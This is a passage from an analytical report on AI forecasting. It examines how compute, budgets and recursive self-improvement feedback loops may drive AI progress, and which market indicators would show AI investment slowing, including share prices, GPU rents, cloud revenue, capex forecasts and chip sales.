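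The proportional link between compute and progress is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that AI cannot speed up AI research without more compute. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If compute growth halved but staff numbers kept growing, the horizon's growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing for the levelling-off in the test data lengthens the delays, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two.

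More recent evidence weakens the proportional link without disproving it. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared, the best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, so the new method seems to have sped up progress without faster growth in training compute. The link could still hold because the index differs from the time horizon, and experimental compute may have grown faster over the same period.

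### Budgets that grow with capability

Multiplying a budget by price-performance treats the budget as given, but better AI could raise it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models several loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the economic loop, better models raise a country's output or a developer's revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make the next models better.

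Growth in compute speeds up by itself if 10% more compute raises yearly compute purchases by more than 10%. Suppose 10% more compute raises capability by 6%, and each 1% gain in capability raises the budget by 1.5%. Purchases then rise 9%, so growth continues but gradually slows. If each 1% gain raised the budget by 2%, purchases would rise 12% and growth would accelerate.

A forecaster can allow for this by linking budgets to AI capability in each scenario. Budgets should grow faster and have a higher ceiling in scenarios where AI improves quickly than in those where it disappoints. Treating budgets and capability as independent would make the extreme outcomes look less likely than they are.

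Nobody has measured how strongly budgets respond to capability. Cunningham and colleagues note that most of what AI developers spend comes from investors who expect future returns, not from current revenue, so the economic loop between capability and budgets can depend on what people think AI will earn. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Large economies respond slowly in any case, so Cunningham and colleagues left the loop out of their calibration.

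Cunningham and colleagues calibrated a model of a feedback loop in which AI helps with research on algorithms. In the model, progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the gain has averaged about 9% since coding agents appeared. That figure relies on Anthropic engineers' reports of a fourfold productivity gain, which is probably too high, but they think the effect is growing.

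Several obstacles could stop either loop:

- The economy may grow too slowly to keep paying for research, a limit they describe as running out of GDP.
- Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
- Algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only about 1.5-fold at small scale, by one estimate they cite. If so, software would improve more slowly once budgets stopped growing.

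### Signs that the budget trend is bending

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, rates both compute trends and capital investment highly as signals of how fast AI is advancing, though it warns that markets can be irrational. Both signals can fail at once because investment pays for the compute. The table lists measures that would change if investors lost confidence, ordered from the fastest to respond to the slowest. The delays are rough judgements.

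| Measure | Delay | Sign of a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices and borrowing costs | Days | Shares fall and stay down, and lenders charge more |
| GPU rents | Weeks | Rents fall for old and new chips together |
| AI and cloud revenue | One quarter | Growth slows although capacity is available |
| Capital expenditure forecasts | One or two quarters | Companies cut plans for reasons other than late deliveries |
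| Chip sales | Two to four quarters | Computing power sold grows less than about 1.5-fold a year |
| New data-centre capacity | One to two years | Builders finish fewer large sites |
| Largest training run | Two years or more | Record runs stop growing |

Share prices give the earliest warning of cuts to AI spending, but also the most false alarms. Cai and Sriram (2026) report in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* that Alphabet's shares fell 10% in October 2026 after it reported more negative free cash flow than analysts expected. The company still planned to raise its capital expenditure significantly in 2027, and one investor said a figure of $300 billion might scare the market. Microsoft's shares rose more than 5% after it reported better cash flow than analysts had forecast. Investors therefore seem to be paying close attention to who funds the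 spending, but one evening's share price moves don't change companies' budgets.

Rents respond to actual use of the chips, but they also fluctuate. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report, rents for the H100 and the newer B200 fell about 23% below their January level in the first quarter of 2026. By late October, H100 rents were 54% above that level and B200 rents were 111% above it, so the early fall was not the start of a glut.

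Estimates of the change in rents vary by source. Asianet Newsable, citing the same data provider that month, put the H100's rise since January at only 35%. Price levels also vary by measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the $2.74 transaction price with a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. S&P Global Energy has since launched daily price assessments for four Nvidia models, which should make rents easier to track.

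Revenue is a slower measure but harder to misread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls it "a singularly important metric of AI capabilities", because growth in compute may slow if the revenue from larger models is limited. Google's cloud business showed no sign of a limit in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion. Cai and Sriram report that customers had signed contracts for another $561 billion, and that Alphabet expected to book more than 55% of that as revenue within two years.

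Spending forecasts come next because companies usually revise them once a quarter. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend more than $640 billion in 2026 when the year began, and by July they had raised that to $720–745 billion. In October the top of the range fell to $740 billion because of the late deliveries to Microsoft, not weaker demand. The companies have less room to keep raising their plans, though. In September, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reported an equity research firm's projection that capital expenditure would leave them almost no cash to spare.

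The computing power sold can grow even when spending falls, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Epoch AI found that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. If spending were flat, the computing power sold would still grow about 1.5-fold a year. It is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so buyers are still increasing their budgets.

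If AI budgets fell, the compute used in the largest training run would be one of the last measures to change. Developers can train for years on chips they have already bought, and they often don't disclose how much compute they used. Many AI forecasts extrapolate this measure, which could still appear to be on trend a year or more after the decline began.
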